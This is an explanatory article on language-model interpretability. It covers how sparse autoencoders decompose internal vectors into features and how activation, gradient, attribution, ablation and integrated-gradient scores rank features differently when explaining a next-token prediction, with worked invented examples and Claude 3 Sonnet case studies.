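# Combining attribution scores with feature activations to explain how a language model predicts its next token

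## How a language model predicts a token, and what sparse features are

A language model writes text by predicting one token, a small piece of text, at a time. It computes each prediction from long lists of internal numbers that a person cannot read directly. Interpretability researchers, who study how such models work internally, try to break these lists down into *features*, which are learned directions that tend to respond to recognisable concepts, such as a city, a bug in code or an expression of sadness. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) analysed the activity halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, and found that on average fewer than 300 features were active on each token, out of as many as 34 million. Hundreds of features may therefore be active over a whole prompt, which leaves the question of which ones explain the next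 token.

An analyst can rank the features by activation (how strongly each one is present) or by attribution (an estimate of how much each one pushed the model toward a particular next word). The two rankings often differ because of what a feature is and where it occurs in the model's calculation.

### From a prompt to a prediction

Given the prompt "The capital of California is", a language model first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. A typical model would produce five tokens here. The model then looks up a vector for each token, which is an ordered list of numbers, several thousand long in a large model. This vector starts a running total at that token's position, and researchers call this total the residual stream. Every later layer reads from the residual stream and adds its result to it.

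Two kinds of layer alternate. An attention layer moves information between positions: at "is", it can bring in information from "capital" and "California", though never from text further on. An MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time and transforms what is already there. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the vector at one position, $\mathbf{a}$ the output of the attention layer and $\mathbf{m}$ the output of the MLP layer that follows, one round of processing amounts to

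$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{x} + \mathbf{a} + \mathbf{m}.$$

Large models repeat this round dozens of times.

After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position, here the one above "is", to score every token in its vocabulary. The raw score of a token is its logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v}},$$

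where $z_w$ is the logit of token $w$ and the sum runs over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary. Only differences between logits count, because adding the same amount to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. Suppose "Sacramento" has a logit of 12 and "Albany" a logit of 9. "Sacramento" is then $e^3$, or about 20, times as probable as "Albany", whatever scores the other tokens have.

For this reason, researchers often explain a logit difference, which is the score of the token they are interested in minus the score of a comparison token. The explanation depends on which comparison token they choose. If it is "Albany", information that points to California rather than New York affects the difference, while information that only points to a city name raises both scores and largely cancels out.

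### How a sparse autoencoder takes a vector apart

The entries of these vectors do not each stand for one concept. Neurons, the individual units inside a layer, are little better. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones. If the hypothesis is right, an analyst should look for concepts in directions rather than in single entries.

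A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, much simpler network that learns such directions. Researchers train it on a large sample of vectors from one place in the language model to rebuild each vector from a few active features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) extracted interpretable features this way from a one-layer language model, and Templeton and colleagues scaled the method to Claude 3 Sonnet.

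The first half of the network, the encoder, calculates how strongly each feature is present:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i).$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the residual-stream vector at one token position, with $D$ entries, and $i$ labels the features from 1 to $F$, the size of the dictionary. The encoder vector $\mathbf{e}_i$ also has $D$ entries. The dot product multiplies matching entries of the two vectors and adds the results, which gives a large number when $\mathbf{x}$ points along $\mathbf{e}_i$. The learned number $b_i$ shifts the dot product up or down, and ReLU replaces anything below zero with zero. The result, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$, is the activation of feature $i$ at that position. If the dot product is 3.2 and $b_i$ is −1.2, the activation is 2.0. With the same $b_i$, a dot product of 0.7 gives −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero, so the feature is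 inactive.

The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the vector:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i.$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the rebuilt vector, $\mathbf{c}$ is a learned constant vector, and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the decoder vector of feature $i$. The feature adds this direction only when it is active.

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following quantity small on average:

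$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|,$$

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The first term penalises poor rebuilding. The second penalises activity, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily. Without the penalty, as Shu and colleagues point out, an SAE could rebuild its input without separating meaningful features at all; with too heavy a penalty it loses information. The length of $\mathbf{d}_i$ appears in the penalty because the network could otherwise dodge it by pairing tiny activations with very long decoder vectors. Templeton and colleagues accordingly report $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ times the length of $\mathbf{d}_i$ as the activation. A popular alternative, the TopK SAE, does without the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations at each position.

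The analyst decides how many features a dictionary has. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes this number from the unknown number of features in the language model itself, and some researchers call the entries of a dictionary "latents" to avoid assuming that the two match. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features, although about 65% of the features in the largest one were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. For one of the Gemma 3 models, Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* offers dictionaries of 16,000 to 1 million features, with targets of 10 to 150 active features per token. The number of features an analyst has to rank therefore depends partly on a setting chosen before training.

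Whatever the setting, an exact equation holds at every position:

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon},$$

where $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ is whatever the SAE failed to rebuild. The activation gives the size of a feature's share in this sum. How far that share moves the logits depends on what the later layers do with the direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, and nothing in the training objective above refers to the next token. A feature can therefore take up a large part of the vector and have little influence on the prediction. Attribution tries to correct for this by multiplying a feature's activation by the sensitivity of the output to its direction. (Transcoders, a related kind of dictionary, read the input of an MLP layer and reproduce its output, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains.)

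### How features get their names

Training produces numbered directions without labels. To name one, researchers run a lot of text through the language model, record where the feature is active, and read the passages with the highest activations. Templeton and colleagues illustrate their features with examples picked from the 20 passages that activate each one most. People can't read the passages for millions of features, so a language model usually writes the descriptions. On Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features, one feature of the small model GPT-2 has two such descriptions, which both mention boroughs but differ in how narrow they make the feature: "locations or places within a specific borough", by GPT-3.5, and "references to geographic locations, specifically boroughs", by GPT-4o mini.

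Researchers can also score a feature's description. *Scaling Monosemanticity* had Claude 3 Opus describe a feature and then predict the feature's activations on text it had not seen. The forum post *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* applied a similar protocol, developed by OpenAI, to the small model Pythia-70M. Dictionary features scored higher than every baseline tested.

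A feature's name can leave out much of what activates it, as the best-known feature of Claude 3 Sonnet shows. The texts that activate it most are nearly all about the Golden Gate Bridge, and it also responds strongly to the opening of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in languages such as Korean, Russian and Greek. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 passages on which the feature was active, from 0 (irrelevant to the bridge) to 3 (a clean match). Passages scored high where the activation was strong and much lower where it was weak. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of critical notes from mid-2024, concluded from these results that at the median activation, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. The notes estimate roughly, by eye, that the name fits less than 10% of the cases in which the feature is active.

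Templeton and colleagues had already noted that features become less specific as they weaken, and argued that the largest activations affect behaviour most. A commenter under the critical notes agreed that removing small activations harms a model's predictions less than removing large ones, but added that the small ones still matter. Both sides seem right. So for anyone studying a single prompt, the strength of the activation on that prompt, compared with the feature's maximum, matters more than the share of all text that fits the feature's name. At a few percent of the maximum, "Golden Gate Bridge" may be the wrong label.

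Even a name that fits perfectly describes when a feature is active and leaves open what the feature does. Passages from a dataset "do not establish causal links to model behaviors", as Templeton and colleagues put it, since a feature could respond reliably to something and then have no function. They ran into the distinction with a feature that was active on bugs in Python, C and Scheme but not on typing errors in English prose. This supported the name "code error" and nothing more. To learn whether the feature had any effect, they had to change it and watch the output. (Descriptions based on the words that a feature's decoder vector promotes are another option.)

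### Ablation and steering

Ablation means changing a feature's activation, usually to zero, at a chosen position while the model runs. The later layers then process the altered vector. The change in the output, for example in the logit difference between "Sacramento" and "Albany", measures how much the feature contributed on that prompt.

Steering means adding or subtracting a feature's direction while the model runs, often at strengths that never occur naturally. When Templeton and colleagues held the code error feature at three times its maximum activation, Claude responded to correct code with an invented error message. It began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when they held the feature for the bridge at ten times its maximum.

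In their steering experiments, Templeton and colleagues replaced only the rebuilt part of the vector and left the error $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ in place, so that any change in the output came from the feature and not from the SAE's imperfect rebuilding. They found that interesting effects typically required activations outside the range seen in ordinary text. A steering result is good evidence that a direction can influence behaviour, but much weaker evidence about whether the feature, at its natural strength, influenced the next token on a given prompt, which is what ablation measures.

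### What the dictionary leaves out

Later layers use the whole vector, including the error, so part of every prediction depends on information that the features don't capture. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance in the model's vectors unexplained. Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but perhaps not to zero. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs of increasing size on one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B and fitted a curve to the unexplained share of variance. The curve levels off at about 0.186, so if the trend continues, even an enormous dictionary with the same number of active features would miss nearly a fifth of the variance. Large dictionaries also did badly on mostly the same passages as small ones. A simple linear formula applied to the original vector could predict about half of the error,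 so the error isn't just noise.

A high score for variance explained can also be misleading. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studies models in which a few extremely large values make the vectors vary mostly along one direction. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well gets an excellent score almost regardless of how well it reconstructs the other directions. The paper's dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. The problem was milder in Google's Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, where the unexplained share of variance outside the dominant direction was about 2.1 times the unexplained share overall.

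The same work shows why ablation results need care. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set each one to zero, then trained more SAEs from different random starting points. In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 expected for 50 features chosen at random. Several features had together been rebuilding the dominant direction while their other components cancelled out, and removing one feature stopped them from cancelling. Its large ablation effect therefore came from how one training run had divided up the vector. The two Gemma 2 models they examined did not show this pattern. In the affected models, training on vectors without the dominant direction raised the share of top-50 features with a match to between 73% and 99.5%.

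Some concepts have no feature of their own. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. For each borough, they took the five most active features at the end of a prompt about it, had Claude describe them, and had a human rater judge whether any description was specific to that borough. This method could miss a feature that Claude described poorly, so the true coverage may be somewhat higher. Across other subjects, concepts that were rarer in the training data consistently required larger dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a dictionary would need on the order of a billion working features to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

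The borough figure dates from 2024, and dictionaries have changed since. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4 and finds that larger dictionaries generally score better on its quality measures. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). It includes SAEs for every layer of Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), whereas Templeton and colleagues covered a single layer. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page, a newer training method that makes a dictionary work at several sizes at once helps these SAEs detect more useful concepts.

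No one seems to have published a recount of the boroughs with a newer dictionary, and there is little reason to expect such a dictionary to be complete. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones and found that some of them improved the smaller SAE, which suggests that it had been missing information. The model, and even the rebuilt vector, may still represent a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues note that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to specify New York City. But a ranking by activation or attribution can include only features in the dictionary. If a borough without its own feature drives a prediction, its influence will show up in more general features or in the error.

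## How activation and attribution scores are calculated

The activation score of a feature is the encoder's output, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$. It does not depend on the model's prediction, so the ranking of features by this score is the same whether the analyst wants to explain why the model gave "Sacramento" a higher probability than "Albany" or why it gave either of them a higher probability than a comma.

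An attribution score multiplies the same activation by the rate at which the output changes as the feature gets stronger. Unlike the activation, this rate depends on which output is being explained, so the analyst has to choose an output before calculating the score.

### From a logit difference to an attribution score

For the choice between "Sacramento" and "Albany", the quantity to explain is the logit difference

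$$y = z_{\text{Sacramento}} - z_{\text{Albany}}.$$

The layers after the SAE's position in the model turn the vector $\mathbf{x}$ into logits, so $y$ is a function of $\mathbf{x}$. Its gradient,

$$\mathbf{g} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial \mathbf{x}},$$

is a list of $D$ numbers, one for each entry of $\mathbf{x}$. Each number gives the rate at which $y$ changes when that entry increases slightly and the other entries stay the same.

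A feature moves many entries at once, in the proportions that its decoder vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ sets. The dot product $\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$ adds up the effects of all these movements and gives the slope of $y$ with respect to the feature's activation. (This is the chain rule of calculus.) Multiplying the slope by the activation gives the attribution score:

$$\mathrm{attr}_i = f_i(\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i).$$

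Templeton and colleagues used this formula for Claude 3 Sonnet. In a hypothetical model whose vectors have only three entries, if $\mathbf{g} = (0.5, -1, 2)$ and $\mathbf{d}_i = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$, the slope is $0.3 + 0 + 1.6 = 1.9$. With an activation of 2, the feature's attribution is 3.8. By this estimate, the feature multiplied the ratio of the probability of "Sacramento" to that of "Albany" by $e^{3.8}$, or about 45.

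The words "would otherwise have been" refer to ablation. Setting feature $i$ to zero removes its share from the vector and leaves $\mathbf{x} - f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$. A first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curve with its tangent at the current point, estimates the output after this change:

$$y\big(\mathbf{x} - f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i\big) \approx y(\mathbf{x}) - f_i(\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i).$$

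Rearranging the terms shows that ablating feature $i$ lowers $y$ by approximately $\mathrm{attr}_i$. This idea predates SAEs. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) described the product of gradient and input as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero. Attribution uses the same estimate, with a feature's activation as the input.

The estimate would be exact if the later layers were linear, but attention and MLP layers both contain nonlinear steps. Where $y$ is smooth, the first term the estimate omits is half the squared activation times the curvature of $y$ in the feature's direction. For the same curvature, doubling the activation quadruples this term, so the estimate is most likely to be misleading for strongly active features, other things being equal.

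Analysts accept this error because attribution takes far less compute than ablation. To ablate features one at a time, Templeton and colleagues needed a separate run of the model for every active feature at every position. With 300 active features at each of 20 positions, that makes 6,000 runs. Attribution takes one forward run and one backward pass, the procedure that training also uses to calculate gradients. The backward pass yields $\mathbf{g}$ at every position, and each feature then requires only a dot product and a multiplication. Templeton and colleagues often used attribution to decide which features to ablate.

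The same arithmetic gives a score to the part of the vector that the SAE failed to rebuild. Taking the dot product of $\mathbf{g}$ with both sides of the exact equation for $\mathbf{x}$ gives

$$\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{c} + \sum_{i=1}^{F}\mathrm{attr}_i + \mathbf{g}\cdot\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}.$$

The last term is the attribution of the reconstruction error. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) include errors alongside features when they work out which parts of a small model, Pythia-70M, produce a behaviour. Their dictionaries left 1–15% of the variance unexplained. If the error's score is large, even the top-ranked features may explain little of the prediction.

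### Choosing the output to explain

The choice of comparison token can completely change how features rank by attribution, because a feature's equal effects on two logits cancel when one is subtracted from the other. For example, if a feature for capital cities adds 3 to the logits of both "Sacramento" and "Albany" but doesn't change the logit of "the", its attribution for "Sacramento" is 0 when the comparison token is "Albany" and 3 when it is "the". Both scores are correct, but the first is about which capital the model named and the second is about why it named a capital at all.

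Templeton and colleagues found that, for a prompt whose answer was "Sacramento", some comparison tokens gave top features that related only broadly to trivia questions or geographical locations. They suspect that such features push the model to continue with a city name instead of, say, rephrasing the question. They also mention that an analyst with no natural comparison token in mind can compare the answer token's logit with the average logit of all tokens.

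Some researchers explain a log-probability instead. The difference between two log-probabilities is the same as the logit difference, since the sum in the softmax formula cancels. The log-probability of a single token behaves differently. Its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \log p(w)}{\partial \mathbf{x}} = \frac{\partial z_w}{\partial \mathbf{x}} - \sum_v p(v)\,\frac{\partial z_v}{\partial \mathbf{x}},$$

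which compares token $w$ with an average of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. When the model is almost certain of $w$, that average is almost entirely $w$ itself, and every feature's score shrinks towards zero. The order of the features on that prompt survives, but in an average over many prompts, the ones on which the model was confident count for less.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that attribution doesn't work with the KL divergence, a popular measure of how far the probabilities after an intervention differ from the original ones. The KL divergence is zero when nothing has changed and can't be negative, so it is at its minimum for the unaltered model, and its gradient there is zero. Every feature would therefore score zero, including those whose removal would change the prediction.

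### Choosing a reference value

Ablation to zero imagines the feature absent. An analyst may prefer to imagine it at some other level $r_i$, and the formula then becomes

$$\mathrm{attr}_i = \big(f_i(\mathbf{x}) - r_i\big)\,(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i).$$

The three common choices of $r_i$ are zero, the feature's average activation over many texts, and its activation on a second prompt. Zero is the simplest. With the average, the score estimates how much the feature's departure from its usual activation mattered. Researchers call the version with a second prompt attribution patching, and it needs one more forward run for that prompt. For example, Marks and colleagues contrast "The teacher" with "The teachers" to study the choice between "is" and "are". Sign conventions also vary between papers. Marks and colleagues report the change in output that the intervention causes, so a feature that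 supports the prediction gets a negative score where the formula above gives a positive one.

In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) suggest choosing a reference by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" They add that it is sometimes best to calculate scores against several references. The choice between zero and the feature's average activation hardly matters for a feature that is rarely active, because its average is close to zero. It matters much more for a feature that is active on nearly every token. If such a feature's activation is 8 on the current prompt and 7.5 on average, a zero reference multiplies its slope by 8, while an average reference multiplies it by 0.5.

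Two OpenAI researchers use an average reference in a slightly different formula. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, want to explain a whole completion, meaning all the text that the model wrote in reply to a prompt. Their output measure is the log-loss $L$, which falls as the completion becomes more probable. With $\mathbf{x}_t$ for the vector at prompt token $t$ and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ for the average vector over a large set of prompts, the score of feature $i$ is

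$$\delta_{i,t} = -\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{x}_t}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i\right)\big((\mathbf{x}_t - \bar{\mathbf{x}})\cdot\mathbf{d}_i\big).$$

The minus sign makes the score positive for a feature that raised the probability of the completion, because increasing that feature's activation lowers the loss.

The second bracket differs from the earlier formula in its reference value and in having no $f_i$. Dupre la Tour and Mossing ignore the encoder for simplicity and measure how far the whole vector points along the decoder vector. This projection can be large even when the encoder gives the feature an activation of zero, because decoder vectors overlap. Suppose an active feature has activation 8, and its decoder vector has a dot product of 0.5 with that of an inactive feature, where both vectors have length 1. The active feature alone then gives the inactive one a projection of 4.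 A high score therefore shows that a direction mattered, but an analyst should check that the encoder output was above zero before attributing the effect to the corresponding dictionary feature.

### Choosing a layer and combining positions

An attribution score covers only the computation after the SAE's layer. The vectors in an early layer may mostly reflect the words of the prompt, while those in a late layer may reflect the word the model is about to write. For some prompts, Templeton and colleagues found mainly features in the middle layer that reflected either the prompt or the upcoming word, and they suspect that most of the relevant computation took place before or after that layer.

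Adding up scores from several layers doesn't solve the problem. If a feature in layer 10 affects the output by activating a feature in layer 20, both receive credit for the same effect, and the sum counts it twice. (Attribution graphs keep track of such links explicitly.)

A feature also has a separate score at every position where it is active. Templeton and colleagues define attribution for a feature at one position, so an analyst who wants to rank features over a whole prompt has to decide how to handle the separate scores. When all prompts follow a template, so that the third token always has the same role, Marks and colleagues treat the same feature at two positions as two different items. For ordinary text, they add up a feature's scores over all positions, which to first order estimates the effect of removing the feature everywhere at once. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average over the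 tokens of the prompt. On a single prompt, this ranks features in the same order as adding, because every feature's total is divided by the same number.

Either way, opposite signs cancel, so a feature that raised the logit difference by 2 at one position and lowered it by 2 at another has a total of zero. Taking absolute values before adding prevents this, but the total then doesn't show whether the feature helped or hurt the prediction. Activations are never negative in the SAEs described above, so they can't cancel, but a feature's rank still depends on how the analyst summarizes them. A feature that is weakly active on every token can rank above one with a single strong peak when the analyst uses the average, and below it when the analyst uses the maximum.

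Attribution scores can also be averaged across prompts. Dupre la Tour and Mossing generate two completions of the same prompt, one with the behaviour they want to explain and one without it, and subtract the second completion's attribution scores from the first's. This cancels whatever supports both completions equally, much as a logit difference cancels a shared preference for city names. They then average the differences over many such pairs.

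### What could cause an output and what did

The slope $\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$ can also be used as a score by itself. It takes as little compute as attribution and ranks features by how much a small increase in each would raise the output, whether or not the feature is active. According to Dupre la Tour and Mossing, ranking by gradient finds features that could cause a completion, so it is better for finding features to steer with. Ranking by attribution finds the features that did cause the completion, because a feature scores high only if it can change the output and was active in the prompt.

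They conclude from this that attribution seems best suited to text the model itself produced, rather than text from another model or a researcher. One can calculate a score for any completion, but it makes little sense to look for what caused the model to write something it didn't write.

Shrikumar and colleagues made a related criticism of gradients in 2017. They considered the lack of a reference value a limitation, because a gradient describes only how the output behaves very close to the current input. Multiplying the gradient by the activation only partly fixes this, because the product has a reference value but still uses the slope at a single point.

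### An invented example with four features

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that four features, A, B, C and D, contribute to a logit difference as follows, where each letter stands for that feature's activation and $y_0$ for everything else:

$$y = y_0 + 4A + 0.05B + \min(C, 2) + 5D.$$

On the current prompt, A has an activation of 0.5, B of 8 and C of 6, while D is inactive. The term $\min(C, 2)$ adds C's activation, up to a limit of 2. The table gives each feature's score, with its rank in brackets. Attribution and ablation both use a reference value of zero.

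| Feature | Activation | Gradient | Attribution | Drop in $y$ under ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 (3rd) | 4 (2nd) | 2.0 (1st) | 2.0 (joint 1st) |
| B | 8 (1st) | 0.05 (3rd) | 0.4 (2nd) | 0.4 (3rd) |
| C | 6 (2nd) | 0 (4th) | 0 (joint 3rd) | 2.0 (joint 1st) |
| D | 0 (4th) | 5 (1st) | 0 (joint 3rd) | 0 (4th) |

The four rankings all differ, even though each was calculated correctly. B is sixteen times as active as A but has a fifth of its effect, because the output barely responds to B. The output depends linearly on both A and B, so their attributions equal their ablation effects. For these two features, attribution therefore corrects the ranking by activation.

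D has the steepest slope of the four. Raising it by 1 would add 5 to the logit difference, which makes it the natural first choice for steering. D is inactive on this prompt, so removing it changes nothing, but its absence may still help to explain the prediction. If D averages 0.3 over other texts, its attribution against that average is $(0 - 0.3)\times 5 = -1.5$, so the logit difference is 1.5 lower than it would be with D at its usual level. With a zero reference, every inactive feature scores zero, even if its absence helps to explain the prediction.

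Attribution goes wrong for C, whose activation is far above the limit of 2. A small change in the activation has no effect, so the slope and the attribution are both zero. Yet removing C altogether takes away 2.0, as much as removing A. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use nearly the same example to argue against gradients. Their function rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that, so at an input of 2 the gradient is zero and the input gets no credit. They argue that any acceptable method should meet a condition they call sensitivity: if an input and its reference differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score.

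Researchers call C's condition saturation. Attribution can also make the opposite error and overestimate a feature's effect. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a ReLU unit that stays at zero until its input passes 10 and then rises with a slope of 1. At an input of 10.1, the unit's output is only 0.1, but gradient times input gives 10.1, about a hundred times the true effect of setting the input to zero. Attribution can therefore miss an important feature or rank a trivial one first. How often either happens in real models has to be measured, and comparisons with ablation have found that the estimate is good in some layers and poor in others.

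### When two features do the same job

Two more features, E and F, each have an activation of 2 and jointly contribute $\min(E + F, 2)$. Their activations add up to 4, twice the limit. For example, a prompt might mention both Hollywood and the Golden Gate Bridge, where either clue would be enough to point the model to California.

The slope is again zero for both E and F, so their attributions are zero too. This time, ablating either feature alone also leaves the logit difference unchanged, because the other still supplies the full 2.0. Removing both lowers it by 2.0. Shrikumar and colleagues use a small network of this type to show that gradients and one-at-a-time changes can both fail in the same case.

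Ablation therefore measures exactly what happens when this one feature goes to zero and everything else at that layer stays the same. It is less suitable for dividing credit among features. The separate effects of ablating two features add up to less than their joint effect when either feature is enough, and to more when the model needs both. For example, if the output is $\min(G, H)$ and both features are at 1, removing either one lowers the output by 1, so the two effects add up to 2 although the pair contributes only 1.

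### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients to deal with flat regions such as C's. Instead of taking the slope only at the actual activations, the method averages it along a path that starts at the reference values and ends at the actual ones. Writing $\mathbf{f}$ for the list of all activations and $\mathbf{r}$ for the list of reference values, the score is

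$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (f_i - r_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial f_i}\bigg|_{\mathbf{r} + \alpha(\mathbf{f} - \mathbf{r})} d\alpha.$$

The number $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the start of the path to 1 at the end, and all features grow in proportion.

On this path, C rises from 0 to 6. The slope is 1 until C reaches 2 and 0 afterwards, so the average slope is one third and the score is $6 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 2.0$. E and F rise together from 0 to 2 and reach their joint limit halfway, so their average slope is one half and each gets a score of $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1.0$. The slope never changes for A and B, so their scores stay the same.

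| Feature | Attribution | Ablated alone | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.4 |

The six features together raise the logit difference by 6.4, and only the last column adds up to that number. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, which means the scores always sum to the difference between the actual output and the output at the reference values.

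The result for E and F depends on moving both features at once. If the analyst leaves F at 2 and moves only E, the output stays constant and E scores zero, just as it does under ablation. Completeness requires this, because when only one feature moves, its score must equal the whole change in output. Integrated gradients along a path for one feature therefore gives the same score as ablation but takes more computation. Its advantage over ablation is that it can score many features along a shared path and divide the credit among those that overlap.

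In practice a computer evaluates the slope at a limited number of points. Marks and colleagues use ten. For C, ten evenly spaced points starting from zero include four with a slope of 1, which gives 2.4 instead of 2.0. Twenty points give 2.1. Sundararajan and colleagues say the method usually takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations. Features in the same layer can share these calculations, but features that feed into one another can't, so the amount of computation also grows with the depth of the model. Marks and colleagues say they could use the method because their models were small.

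*SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) uses a shortcut that averages the slopes at the two ends of the path. This happens to be exact for E and F. For C it gives $6 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 3.0$, which is 50% too high but still much better than zero. The shortcut comes from earlier work, which found it comparable to the full method when the two prompts differ only in small, specific ways. C changes more than that, from zero to three times the limit.

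Shrikumar and colleagues proposed a different remedy, DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's actual value with its reference value and passes the differences back through the network. It would also give C a score of 2.0, in a single backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function, which can't happen with scores built from true gradients.

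### How much the path matters

E and F each receive 1.0 partly by convention. If the path raised E to its full value first and F afterwards, E would get 2.0 and F nothing. The reverse order would give F the full 2.0. All three divisions satisfy completeness. The straight path gives E and F equal scores because they have the same role and the same values. This property is called symmetry.

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that among methods of this kind, only the straight-path method always respects symmetry. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later papers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. It also offers other sets of conditions that only the straight-path method satisfies. Researchers still experiment with other paths, which, according to *Using the Path of Least Resistance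 to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), keep the remaining guarantees and may lose only symmetry.

For someone studying a prompt, a simple example from the 2017 paper matters more than the mathematical dispute. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, which are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input at 1, because it limits the output all along the path. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over every order of switching the inputs on, gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer "seems somewhat subjective". They prefer the straight path partly because it takes less computation, as the number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of inputs. They also suspect that switching inputs on one by one produces combinations unlike anything in the network's training data. The straight path raises a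 similar concern, since a vector with every feature at 30% of its activation may never occur in ordinary text.

### Which features a score cannot tell apart

Each score leaves out information that more precise measurement can't recover. Activation doesn't distinguish B from C because both are strongly active, even though removing C would reduce the output five times as much as removing B. A gradient doesn't distinguish an active feature from an inactive one that could affect the output. In the example, it ranks D above A even though D is inactive.

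Attribution against zero gives C, D, E and F the same score of zero, because C is saturated, D is absent, and E and F duplicate each other. An analyst who takes zero attribution to mean "irrelevant" is right only about D, and only if absence doesn't count as relevant. Adding the activations distinguishes D from the other three. It doesn't distinguish C from E and F, or any of these three from a strongly active feature that does nothing, as B would be if its remaining slope were removed.

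Ablating the features one at a time identifies C, but E and F still look like the useless version of B. Integrated gradients distinguishes E and F from that version of B, but it gives each a score of 1.0, just as it would for two independent features that each contribute 1.0. Removing one of those independent features would lower the logit difference by 1.0, while removing E alone doesn't change it. Someone who used this score to predict the effect of deleting a feature could be badly wrong.

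To detect the overlap directly, the analyst has to ablate E and F together and compare the result with the two separate ablations. Testing every pair this way soon becomes impractical, since 300 active features at one position form 44,850 pairs. Even testing all of them would not reveal that a prediction rests on three interchangeable clues.

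## Case studies of single prompts in Claude 3 Sonnet

Activation and attribution also rank features differently in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, first published in May 2024 and released again as a preprint in May 2026, Templeton and colleagues gave the model two unfinished sentences. They ranked its features by each score and compared the rankings with the results of ablating every active feature. The attribution rankings were much closer to the ablation results. On a prompt about the basketball player Kobe Bryant, three of the five features with the largest effects ranked 70th or lower by activation.

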